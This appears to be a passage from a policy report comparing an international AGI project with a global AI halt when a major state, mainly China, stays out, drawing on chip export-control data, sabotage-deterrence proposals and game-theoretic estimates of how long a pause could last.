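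Members could deny a holdout advanced chips because few companies can make them. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the processors. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Two South Korean companies and one American company dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies the processor with data. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

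Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which a country could import the most advanced chips only if it met an international agency's standards for regulating frontier AI. He would combine this with an AI project run by the United States and its allies. The MIRI draft, which calls for a halt, would also withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from non-members. Withholding chips could support either approach, provided that supplier countries cooperated and members did not resell their chips or rent them to the holdout. Resale and rental would be easier to catch under a halt because inspectors would watch every large cluster. Members of a project would still buy frontier chips for ordinary business, so there would be more places from which chips could be diverted.

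Expert help is harder to withhold. Under the MIRI draft, members would bar their citizens and companies from funding, teaching, equipping or otherwise assisting banned research anywhere in the world. A researcher who moved to a holdout could face arrest. Members would also pay former AI developers to do safer work, which would make them more expensive for a holdout to hire. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. These measures could seriously hinder a small country that needed to import experts, but China trains its own.

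A project would also have to protect its model weights from theft. Forethought's plan would divide the encrypted weights among the founders so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Keeping the weights safe would take far better security than AI companies had in 2024, when, according to Belfield, none had reached the third of RAND's five security levels. That level would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but keeping out a foreign government requires the fourth or fifth. Members of a halt would have less to protect because they would not be producing new frontier models, but a holdout could still steal an existing model and build on it.

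### What US chip controls have done to China

The US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, that complied with the tightened rules. The United States began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and lifted the restrictions in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip.

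In December 2025, President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the stronger H200 chip to China. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the new rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. In November, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

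The US government tightened its chip export rules again that month. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre worldwide that will provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the chips might end up in China, but makes an exception for American companies. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so it is too recent to have had measurable results.

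Despite these reversals, China has a small share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that, excluding smuggled chips, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, and that their share was falling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to China, including chips made there, and 72% to the United States. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, and estimates a total of 2.8 million H100 equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), about an eighth of the world total.

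Smuggling has weakened the controls considerably. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. The true figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. A coalition that relied on chip denial would need to track chips much better than the United States has.

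Denial also leaves a holdout with the chips it already has. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers might use 40% of that in training. If China gathered a tenth of the chips in ChinaTalk's total in one place, it could finish a training run at Intelsat for AGI's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP in about three and a half months. That might be difficult, since many are abroad or in use for other work. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

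### Can China replace foreign chips?

China's production of AI chips has grown quickly. Huawei, the country's leading AI chip designer, reportedly made 200,000 of one model in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China that year, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* puts deliveries by all Chinese makers at 1.65 million.

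These chips are much weaker than Nvidia's. Huawei's most powerful one has about half the computing performance of the H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022. Many of the chips also contain foreign parts. Of the 1.5 million chips expected in 2026, about 510,000 use HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled, and only 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM. The other 750,000 use a slower kind of memory. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of each company's annual output in H100 equivalents.

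| Year and source of memory | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources | 880,000 | 23 million |
| 2028, only Chinese-made HBM | About 1 million | Nearly 100 million |
| 2030, if Chinese HBM production grows very fast | 12–18 million | No estimate |

Even the optimistic figure for 2030 is less than a fifth of what Nvidia could produce in 2028. Huawei could exceed these projections, since the Chinese government is determined to expand the industry. But even if the projections were several times too low, China would still be far behind.

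Critics of export controls object that the controls encourage China to become self-sufficient. Chinese experts made this argument in *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times. One plausible mechanism is that when Chinese AI companies have to use Huawei's chips, they find faults in the hardware and software, and their feedback helps Huawei improve both.

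Denying China advanced chips probably speeds up its effort to replace them, but China would be trying to replace American chips anyway. Its government restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 even after the United States had agreed to sell it. Money and effort also do not quickly remove the physical limits on chipmaking. Epoch AI expects China to lack its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030, and Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least then. Denial therefore looks worthwhile for a project that needs a few years, but members cannot count on it working for decades if a project or halt needs that long.

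### Why Chinese AI is closer than Chinese chips

Chip controls have affected Chinese models less than they have affected Chinese compute. In one direct sign of harm, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. But the AI Futures Project still puts China only four to eight months behind. Four years of partial restrictions have therefore not produced a lead of several years, though this does not show that the controls failed, since nobody can observe how close China would have come without them.

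The likely reason is that Chinese companies can copy American ideas without having American chips. As a rough estimate from the simplified version of Gan's model, cutting a follower's research compute to a quarter would halve the speed of its own research. If the follower started with the same gap, its catch-up time would rise from 12 months to about 16.

If members also halved diffusion by preventing theft and distillation, the follower would do everything at half speed and take about 24 months to catch up. For chip controls alone to raise the catch-up time to 36 months, they would have to cut the follower's compute by a factor of about 900. Members would therefore gain more from combining chip controls with better security than from chip controls alone, though even the combination would probably not give a project three years before China caught up.

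### Trade penalties and sanctions

Forethought's project would exclude countries that were not in good standing from AI-related trade and ask supplier countries outside the project not to sell them chips. The MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests banning imports of AI services from non-members, partly to protect members' companies. Otherwise, a company that ignored safety rules could charge less than its competitors, which would then lobby their governments to leave the agreement or never join. If this did not work, members could impose broader economic sanctions and visa bans.

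Such penalties could support a project or a halt equally well, but they need large markets and members willing to bear the cost. A narrow ban on Chinese AI services would not cost China much now, because its six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. A ban on everything made with AI would cost it far more, since it might eventually cover most manufactured goods. But that ban would also hurt members that depend on Chinese goods, so they might not enforce it for long.

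Members would need to stop other countries from helping the holdout avoid the penalties. They might try something like the new American chip rule, under which countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, stricter licensing or a lower status in the export control system. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals also used trade restrictions against non-members, but no country thought those chemicals would decide the balance of power.

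The MIRI Technical Governance Team cites the precedent of North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, developed nuclear weapons and suffered crippling sanctions. The example is discouraging because the sanctions did not make North Korea give up its weapons. They may have deterred other countries from following it, but a project with one determined holdout needs to stop that holdout. Sanctions also take years to do most of their damage, so a government that expected to have AGI in two years might decide it could bear them until then.

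### Threatening to disrupt a holdout's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes the best-known case for threats. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that no major power would let a rival build superintelligence unopposed, because a rival that lost control of it would endanger everyone and one that kept control could dominate everyone else. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it finished, and knowing this would deter any state from trying.

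Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would begin by spying on a rival's project and might then secretly interfere with its training. If that failed, the state could escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then physical strikes, and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think strikes would probably be unnecessary. They also think defence is impractical, because an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build and would still be vulnerable to hackers and insiders.

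To manage the standoff, each side would have to know what the other was prepared to attack, and why. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend putting large data centres far from cities and allowing inspections, so that rivals can tell a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary consumer service. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that each side must be able to see what the other is doing and to sabotage it. If only one side could do so, it would face little deterrence itself.

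For a joint project, the main problem with threatening sabotage is that China could sabotage a US-led project as easily as the project's members could sabotage China's. Hendrycks and colleagues treat an international consortium as a variant of the "monopoly strategy", which they reject because rivals would not wait quietly for it to succeed.

A halt suits this kind of deterrence better because its members would have no frontier project for a holdout to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues reject voluntary moratoriums too, because they expect states to break a treaty that isn't enforced. The MIRI draft partly addresses this by allowing action against any state, member or not, that is credibly moving towards superintelligence. The others could impose sanctions, then use cyberattacks, and finally seize or disable its hardware. A member that withdrew would have to help neutralise its large chip clusters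 over 12 months, and would still face these measures if it then raced.

One objection to sabotage is that nobody can safely attack a nuclear-armed holdout. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites sabotage against the nuclear programmes of Nazi Germany, Iran and North Korea as precedents, but none of these countries had an arsenal like China's or America's. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before China had a bomb, but did not go through with it.

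Supporters can reply that covert sabotage is much less likely than a missile to start a war. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, so a state might not realise that a rival had interfered. But this also makes sabotage a poor warning, because a state that doesn't know it is under attack has no reason to back down. And a state whose training fails by accident might blame a rival and retaliate.

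Covert options may also disappear. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that better surveillance and security could make AI projects very hard to sabotage, which would leave only the threat of missiles and make the situation dangerously unstable. A joint project needs excellent security to stop a holdout from stealing its weights, but the same security would make it harder for the holdout to disrupt the project without using force. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest formal agreements not to fortify data centres, which might help if each side could still protect its weights.

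The standoff is unlikely to last for decades. At best, it might give governments some years to negotiate. That could be enough time to solve a moderately difficult alignment problem, but a longer effort would need an agreement that the holdout had some reason to keep.

### Would threats make a holdout more determined?

A holdout that feared domination might take sanctions and sabotage as proof that it was right, and see its own AGI as its only protection against the coalition. To avoid this, Forethought proposes that non-members also benefit from the project, so that they have less reason to steal its weights or race against it. Members would have to offer these benefits before they began making threats, and the holdout would need to believe that it could still get them if it stopped racing.

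Threats are also easier to accept from countries that follow the same rules. Members of a halt would be asking a holdout to do what they had already done, whereas members of a joint project would be forbidding it to build something they intended to build themselves. The Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as a similar prohibition.

One possible remedy is a shared off-switch, which Hendrycks and colleagues mention as a way to make deterrence more stable. Intelsat for AGI proposes giving off-switches only to the project's founders. If China also had one, it could stop the project when it felt threatened instead of attacking it. But China could also use the switch to delay the project while its own developers caught up. The United States would be unlikely to agree unless China accepted a similar switch on its own data centres.

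Recent events suggest that denying a country chips does not rule out cooperation with it. The United States announced its November 2026 chip rule in the same week that Trump was due to visit China. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports that the administration was divided over chip sales and was preparing for a Chinese response. Trump and Xi still reached their agreement on military decisions, though it did not require either side to give up any frontier development.

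### When the holdout controls part of the supply chain

The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that if a coalition included China, the United States and their close allies, no outside country could realistically make the most advanced AI chips. This is probably right, but measures to restrain a holdout are weaker if the holdout is China or the United States, because each controls things that the members need.

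China is more vulnerable to a chip embargo than the United States. Epoch AI estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in the supply of semiconductors. But China refines most of the world's rare-earth metals, which many electronics manufacturers need, and could withhold them in return. It could also call home its researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a large share of the top researchers in any American superintelligence project would have to be Chinese nationals. If they left, or the project excluded them for security reasons, the project might lose more expertise than the holdout.

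If the United States were the holdout, the members would have much less power over it. Forethought suggests that, besides withholding chipmaking equipment, they could threaten to sell it to China, forbid their citizens to work on American AI projects and close their markets to American AI. Such threats might persuade the United States to negotiate while it was still building up its compute. But they would do little about the chips already in its data centres, and the United States could retaliate by cutting off the members' supply of Nvidia chips.

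If the United States and China both stayed outside the project, its members would have little compute, but they would still have ASML, TSMC and the South Korean memory makers if all the relevant governments joined. An embargo on both powers would slow the growth of frontier AI more than any other measure available to the members. But they would have to maintain it under pressure from the world's two largest economies, and either power could break it by offering one supplier country a good enough deal.

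## Does a halt fail in the same way?

A halt has the same basic weakness as a joint project, because a state that keeps building will eventually overtake the states that have stopped. A halt would probably fail more slowly, since its members would produce nothing new for the holdout to copy. But the members would be less able to win a race they could not prevent. The best-known plans avoid much of this problem by assuming the United States and China both take part.

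### A halt led by the United States and China

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would start with the United States and China, and other countries would join later. The two governments would form an Executive Council that could act only when both agreed. Either government could veto decisions of the technical body that ran the inspections.

Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from both American and Chinese on-site inspectors, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). Developers could add no more than 10²³ FLOP of further training to an existing model. The 16 H100s allowed outside monitored facilities would have to train continuously for about five years to reach the banned level.

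Compute limits would not be enough. Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, about four years from now, a run of 10²² FLOP would produce a model as capable as a 10²⁴ FLOP run produces today. A December 2025 post by MIRI suggests that the rate might be as high as 60-fold a year for developers who are catching up, which would shorten the four years to just over one.

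The draft therefore restricts research too. Members would ban work on methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and could also restrict research on more efficient AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers and check that approved training runs used only methods on an approved list.

Scher and colleagues say that a halt has to cover every country. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, it "might buy around six months" before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China paused too, but the two countries did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

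The six-month figure looks like an estimate of the current lead. Catching up with a country that had stopped would probably take longer, about seven to twelve months by the estimates discussed earlier, because the follower would run out of new ideas to copy. The estimate of a couple of years could be too low for the same reason. In either case, the follower would only have reached the point where the leading country stopped, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence.

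A halt would require the United States to give up its technological lead, which Scher and colleagues list among the drawbacks of their plan, but would spare China a race that it is currently losing. China might therefore accept a halt more readily than a US-led project, while the United States might accept it less readily.

The authors think neither government was worried enough about superintelligence in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, so they propose building up to one in stages. The two countries would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits. In September 2026 Xi and Trump agreed to a channel for reporting AI incidents, which resembles part of the second stage, but so far they have not agreed to anything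 resembling the third.

### How countries outside could undermine it

The MIRI Technical Governance Team discusses how non-members could undermine a halt other than by building superintelligence. Several of these dangers involve members' own people and companies. Even a few frontier researchers who moved abroad could help a non-member a great deal. A member government could also secretly move banned research to a country without inspectors, and even the suspicion of this would damage trust between members.

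Non-members could make the compute limits less effective by improving algorithms and chips. The team thinks a country with little compute would need many years to cancel out the members' advantage this way. If a non-member released a better model than members were allowed to build, members would also have to worry about who used it, since it could be dangerous without further training.

Other problems would make the halt less attractive to join. Besides undercutting companies in member countries, companies outside the halt would lobby their own governments to stay out, because they would profit if superintelligence went well but would not have to pay for the damage if it killed everyone. Members would also have to monitor every country that stayed out, which would cost the most at the beginning, when many countries needed monitoring and few members shared the work.

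The most serious threat would be a single holdout state trying to reach superintelligence because it thought it could get there before anyone stopped it. Other countries would probably sabotage the attempt, but if they had chips of their own and doubted that sabotage would work, they might drop the halt and race as well.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team nevertheless concludes that "partial adoption is not a deal-breaker". It reasons that most of these dangers disappear if non-members have no advanced chips. Members would refuse to supply new ones, and the chips non-members already had would wear out or become obsolete. Sanctions and sabotage would deal with whatever remained.

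This is a good argument about most countries, but it does not cover a major power. A small state that refused to join would have few chips and no way to make more, so experts who moved there would have little to work with. The team calls it "vital" that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join, and thinks a halt by the leading country alone would most likely be insufficient. Partial adoption therefore means that a halt can survive without most smaller countries, provided that it includes the United States and China.

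Scher and colleagues want membership in the halt to be at least as wide as that of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside that treaty and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea built them after leaving. The treaty can still count as a success because the number of nuclear states stayed low. But Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence as dangerous as a large thermonuclear war, so by their own standard a halt would have failed if four states built one.

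### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is the full scenario for Plan A, the proposed slowdown by the United States and China. It is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the two governments make a deal in 2029. Their companies keep training better models in data centres that both sides inspect, under a capability ceiling that rises for both countries at the same time. In the mid-2030s they pause, with AI at about the level of top human experts.

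Plan A gives other countries a minor role. They would follow the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, says on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that their membership "isn't strictly necessary", because no other country can do much with AI. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, say the agreement would eventually include every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain.

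The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips and that the other 1.5% would take more than a decade to become dangerous, according to Astral Codex Ten. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the team expresses "substantial uncertainty" about its modelling. The estimate is about cheating by a member, whereas China could use all its chips if it never joined.

Plan A would also be more exposed to an outsider than MIRI's draft in one respect. It would require frontier companies to publish their algorithms, though not the weights of their best models. This would help researchers everywhere check whether a company was being careless, and it is also intended to help other companies and countries catch up. But a racing holdout could read the publications too, so its progress from diffusion would speed up, and only a shortage of chips would hold it back. MIRI's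 draft would restrict the same kind of research and forbid members to share it.

The AI Futures Project also considered a complete stop, which it calls Plan S. In advice quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, it favors a complete stop if the deal would be stable and more capable AI would either not help much with safety early on or be too dangerous to be worth the help. It favors Plan A if the deal is likely to break down and more capable AI would be both safe and useful. The group thinks even a well-run stop could plausibly collapse within a decade or so, and points out that the START treaties on nuclear arms fell apart after thirty years.

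So a major country can become a holdout years after everyone has joined a halt. How dangerous this would be depends on what happened to the chips in the meantime. Scher and colleagues, whose draft would leave existing chips running, concede that a country that broke away might move quickly, whereas rebuilding the infrastructure could take a decade or more if members had dismantled it.

Kokotajlo expects that if the race resumed under Plan A, it would have ten or even a hundred times as much compute as without the deal. The plan's remedy is to build China's new data centres in Canada and America's in Mongolia, where the rival's forces could easily reach them. If the deal collapsed, each side would be expected to destroy its own chips rather than let the other capture them. This might work, but both governments would have to give up an enormously valuable asset during a crisis.

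### Why a pause becomes harder to keep

Gan uses a game between two countries to calculate how long a pause could last. Both have stopped development, and the follower is six months behind the leader. They agree on how much monitoring to pay for, then each decides whether to keep the agreement or secretly resume. If inspectors discover a secret programme in time, the other country restarts and the two race.

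Each country values the possible outcomes as follows:

- 2.5 if both keep the pause;
- 3.2 if it secretly advances and nobody finds out in time;
- 1.0 if both race;
- 0.6 if it waits while the other advances.

A country will keep the pause if cheating is worth no more than 2.5 on average. This requires a 32% chance of discovery, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. The discovery has to come within the response window, the time a country has to act before a secret programme has gained a decisive advantage. A shorter window means that inspectors must work faster to have the same chance:

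monitoring needed = 0.383 / response window in months

Here monitoring means the monthly rate at which inspectors would discover a secret programme if one existed. A pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, but each unit of monitoring reduces that advantage by 27, so neither country will accept a rate above 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056 a month. Combining the two limits gives a minimum response window of 6.9 months.

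The window is the time the follower needs to catch up with a leader that has stopped. It is 12 months at the start of the pause, then shrinks even though neither country's AI improves. In the model, both countries double their compute every six months by adding chips, so a follower that begins cheating later can do research faster. If it begins after a year of pausing, it could catch up in 8.6 months, and if it begins after two years, in 5.7 months. After 18.9 months of pausing, the window falls below 6.9 months, and from then on enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the pause is worth.

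The table gives the last month in which the agreement can hold under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| Base case | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
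| Follower's own research runs at 42% of the leader's speed, not 13% | 2.5 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer and so more valuable. In the example, it lowers the risk of catastrophe under the agreement from 10% to 6.8%. This makes cheating less tempting and both countries willing to pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.4 months is enough.

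Halving the cost of monitoring lowers the minimum window to about 3.4 months. The agreement then holds until month 31.8 of a planned 36-month pause. By that point, a cheater has too little time left to catch up before the scheduled restart.

Plan A's pause is meant to last about five years, longer than any of these, but Plan A expects monitoring to be cheap. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. Gan's costs are not in dollars, so these figures can't be matched to a row of the table.

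The dates deserve little confidence because Gan chose the values of the outcomes without evidence. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. In the underlying simulation, a leader that waited out the full 36 months while the follower cheated would fall behind but still reach the end of the takeoff period first. If the model counted only who finished first, cheating would be less tempting.

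Other assumptions may make the agreement look stronger than it is. A 32% chance of discovery is enough to deter a government that calculates as the model assumes, but a government that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of escaping discovery. The threat to restart the race also has to be believable. If racing carried the 80% risk of catastrophe in Gan's main scenario, a country that caught its rival cheating would at first do better to keep waiting, and its rival would know this. The agreement could then hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research had made a race more survivable and before the response window became too short.

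### The same holdout against a project and a halt

Gan's game is about a member that breaks an agreement, not a state that never joined one. A holdout would not admit inspectors or pay for monitoring, and faster detection would do little to restrain a country that was building openly. Growing compute would still matter, because a holdout that waited two years before racing could catch up twice as fast as one that started on the first day.

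None of these papers compares a halt with a joint project facing the same racing holdout. The comparison below is an inference from their arguments, and its figures come from applying Gan's equations to a case Gan did not study. Suppose China is six months behind a US-led coalition and keeps building. Until China reaches the frontier, it makes no difference whether the coalition has agreed to a halt or paused a joint project.

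If the project pauses for 12 months and then restarts at full speed, it completes the takeoff period in month 23. China, which can copy the project's new work, completes it in about month 32. If the frontier stays halted instead, China has to make all the remaining discoveries itself and takes about 48 months. Restarting therefore lets the project finish first, but it also brings China's AGI forward by 16 months. The earlier date would not matter if the project could use its own AGI to end the danger from China's. If it could not, the world would have two AGIs within three years, rather than only China's after four.

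Stopping the supply of chips would also slow a holdout more under a halt. Chip controls alone do little to delay a follower that is catching up to the frontier, because it covers most of that distance by copying. Once it passes a halted frontier, it has nothing left to copy, and its speed depends on its own compute. The table shows how long a holdout would take to complete the takeoff period if everyone else stayed stopped.

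| Holdout's compute | Own research at 13% of the leader's speed | Own research at 45% of the leader's speed |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every six months | 4 years | 2.5 years |
| Doubles every three years | 11 years | 5 years |
| Stops growing | 21 years | 6.5 years |

The middle row is the most realistic if China is cut off from foreign chips. China has the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s and might make another million a year by 2028, so its stock would take almost three years to double. The 13% and 45% speeds are the low and high estimates from the earlier discussion of catch-up time.

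These figures are rough, and the longest are the least reliable. The model leaves out sudden breakthroughs, and a much more efficient training method could make the holdout's shortage of chips irrelevant. The model also starts from AI that can already automate machine learning engineering, so a halt that began earlier would gain whatever time the holdout needed to reach that point. Still, denying chips could plausibly add years to a halt but only months to a project's lead. A project could get the same benefit only by keeping its own development stopped, which would make it a halt in practice.

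A halt would also make a dangerous training run easier to recognise. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, members would presume that any unauthorised development above the limits was an attempt to build superintelligence. No member could have a legitimate reason for a very large run, so a large cluster running outside the monitored facilities would be suspicious wherever it was. If members of a joint project objected to such a run, they would be objecting to something they were doing themselves, as the previous section noted.

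A halt's great disadvantage is that its members could not outrun a holdout they failed to restrain. By the time they abandoned the halt, the holdout might have been ahead for a year or more. They would have banned the relevant research, moved many of the researchers into other work and perhaps closed some chip factories. A paused project, by contrast, would still have its staff, its data centres and current plans for the next model. Gan assumes that a country can resume at full speed either immediately or a month or two after deciding to, which seems optimistic after a halt of several years.

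Scher and colleagues recognise that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a covert superintelligence project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. An open holdout would pose the same choice sooner. If alignment was still unsolved, resuming development would give the members a chance of building superintelligence first, but their system might be no safer than the holdout's.

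Members might plan to end the halt once they have set up a joint project, which is one of the possible conditions in MIRI's draft. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) doubts that they would manage it. Such a project could need unprecedented coordination, and if it succeeded it could become more powerful than any of the states that created it, so few states would have much reason to want it. A condition this hard to meet could keep the halt in place even after a holdout had overtaken the members.

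### When each plan works

Which plan copes better with a holdout depends mainly on whether alignment work can be finished before the holdout catches up, and on whether members can deny the holdout chips.

| | Members can deny the holdout chips | Members cannot deny the holdout chips |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment takes less than the catch-up time** | The project finishes its safety work and stays ahead. A halt is also safe but delays the benefits of AGI. | The project can still stay ahead if it restarts on time. A halt has to end within about a year or its members lose the lead. |
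| **Alignment takes longer** | A halt might gain 5 to 11 years. The project gains as much only if it stays stopped. | The holdout builds AGI in about 2.5 to 4 years if everyone else stays stopped. The project could finish sooner, but without having solved alignment. |

If alignment takes only a few months, a project is better than a halt whether or not chip controls work. The project can pause to do the research and then build AGI, whereas a halt would risk the lead to gain more time than alignment needs.

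If alignment is hard and the holdout can be denied chips, this reverses. The project would have to choose between restarting too early and giving up its lead, and a restart would speed up the holdout. A halt would give up the lead from the beginning in return for several more years before anyone built AGI. After the first of those years, the holdout would have the best AI in the world and could use it for military or commercial advantage. A government that feared subordination to its rival as much as extinction would have little reason to accept a halt.

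If alignment is hard and members cannot keep chips from the holdout, neither plan does what its supporters want. The least bad outcome is that members solve alignment after the holdout has overtaken them but before it has built AGI. Three years of research might be enough if the holdout is slow, but not if it needs only two and a half years to build AGI. Once members had solved alignment, they would have to give the holdout their results and persuade it to use them. They could do this under either a halt or a paused project, if they kept funding safety research and published it.

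If China is the holdout, the evidence points to the bottom row, since most people who expect alignment to be hard think it will take more than a year. Which column applies is less certain, because American export controls have a mixed record.

If the United States is the holdout, it already has its chips and would be ahead from the first day. A halt or a joint project without the United States would leave the most advanced AI development untouched.

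## How many holdouts could a project or a halt survive?

A joint project or a halt could survive dozens of holdouts that lack the compute to reach the frontier, but probably only one that has enough, and only for a limited time. The number of signatories is therefore a poor guide to whether a treaty is safe. A treaty signed by every country except China would still face a holdout with about 15% of the world's AI compute, while one signed by only the United States and China would cover about 90% of that compute.

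Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, also treats hardware as more important than the number of holdouts. Barnett thinks governments might manage a few non-complying states through diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force. But if those states held enough untracked chips, restraint could become infeasible. The absolute number of untracked chips matters because inspectors might monitor nearly all the world's chips and still miss enough for one dangerous training run.

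### Total effort or the weakest link

A public good is a benefit that people enjoy whether or not they helped to provide it, such as a stable climate. Its supply often depends on everyone's total effort. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, so a climate treaty can help even if some countries don't join.

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. With a "weakest-link" good, the smallest contribution determines how much everyone gets. If each landowner on a low-lying island builds a stretch of sea wall, the island is only as protected as its lowest stretch, so any one landowner can leave everyone at risk by building too low. With a "best-shot" good, only the largest contribution counts.

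In *Why Cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett applied such distinctions to international problems. AI Impacts (2016) reproduces his categories and applies them to superintelligence. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link problem, because one country that fails can reinfect the rest. Deflecting an asteroid is a best-shot problem, and protecting the ozone layer depends on total effort. Barrett puts nuclear non-proliferation in a separate category, "mutual restraint", because it requires countries to refrain from doing something.

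Not building misaligned AGI is also a form of restraint, but it works much like a weakest-link good if a disaster anywhere would harm everyone. Suppose ten states build AGI, nine with a 1% chance each of causing a catastrophe and the tenth with a 50% chance. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.99⁹ × 0.5, or about 46%. Eliminating the risk from all nine careful states would raise it only to 50%, whereas stopping the tenth would raise it to 91%. The weakest link is the least careful state among those able to build AGI, since a state that cannot build it adds no risk of this kind whether or not it signs an agreement.

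AI Impacts treats the technical work of controlling superintelligence as a best-shot good, since one country's solution could protect everyone. But a holdout would have to learn the solution and use it. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, point out that some safety research also makes AI more capable, so governments may not want to share it with rivals. Keeping chips from holdouts is closer to a total-effort problem, because several small holdouts could pool their chips.

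Safety would also be closer to a best-shot good if the first aligned AGI could shut down every other project. A joint project could then tolerate several holdouts if it finished first. This is a weak basis for deciding how many holdouts to accept, because members would be relying on an untested ability to stop other countries' programmes.

### When a smaller state becomes a capable one

A state with too little compute today may have enough later, because the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. Suppose the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, and a holdout has a fraction f of the compute required today. Then:

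years until the holdout can reach that level = ln(1/f) / ln r

If the requirement falls threefold a year, a holdout that starts with 10% of it will meet it in about 2.1 years, one with 1% in about 4.2 years, and one with 0.1% in about 6.3 years.

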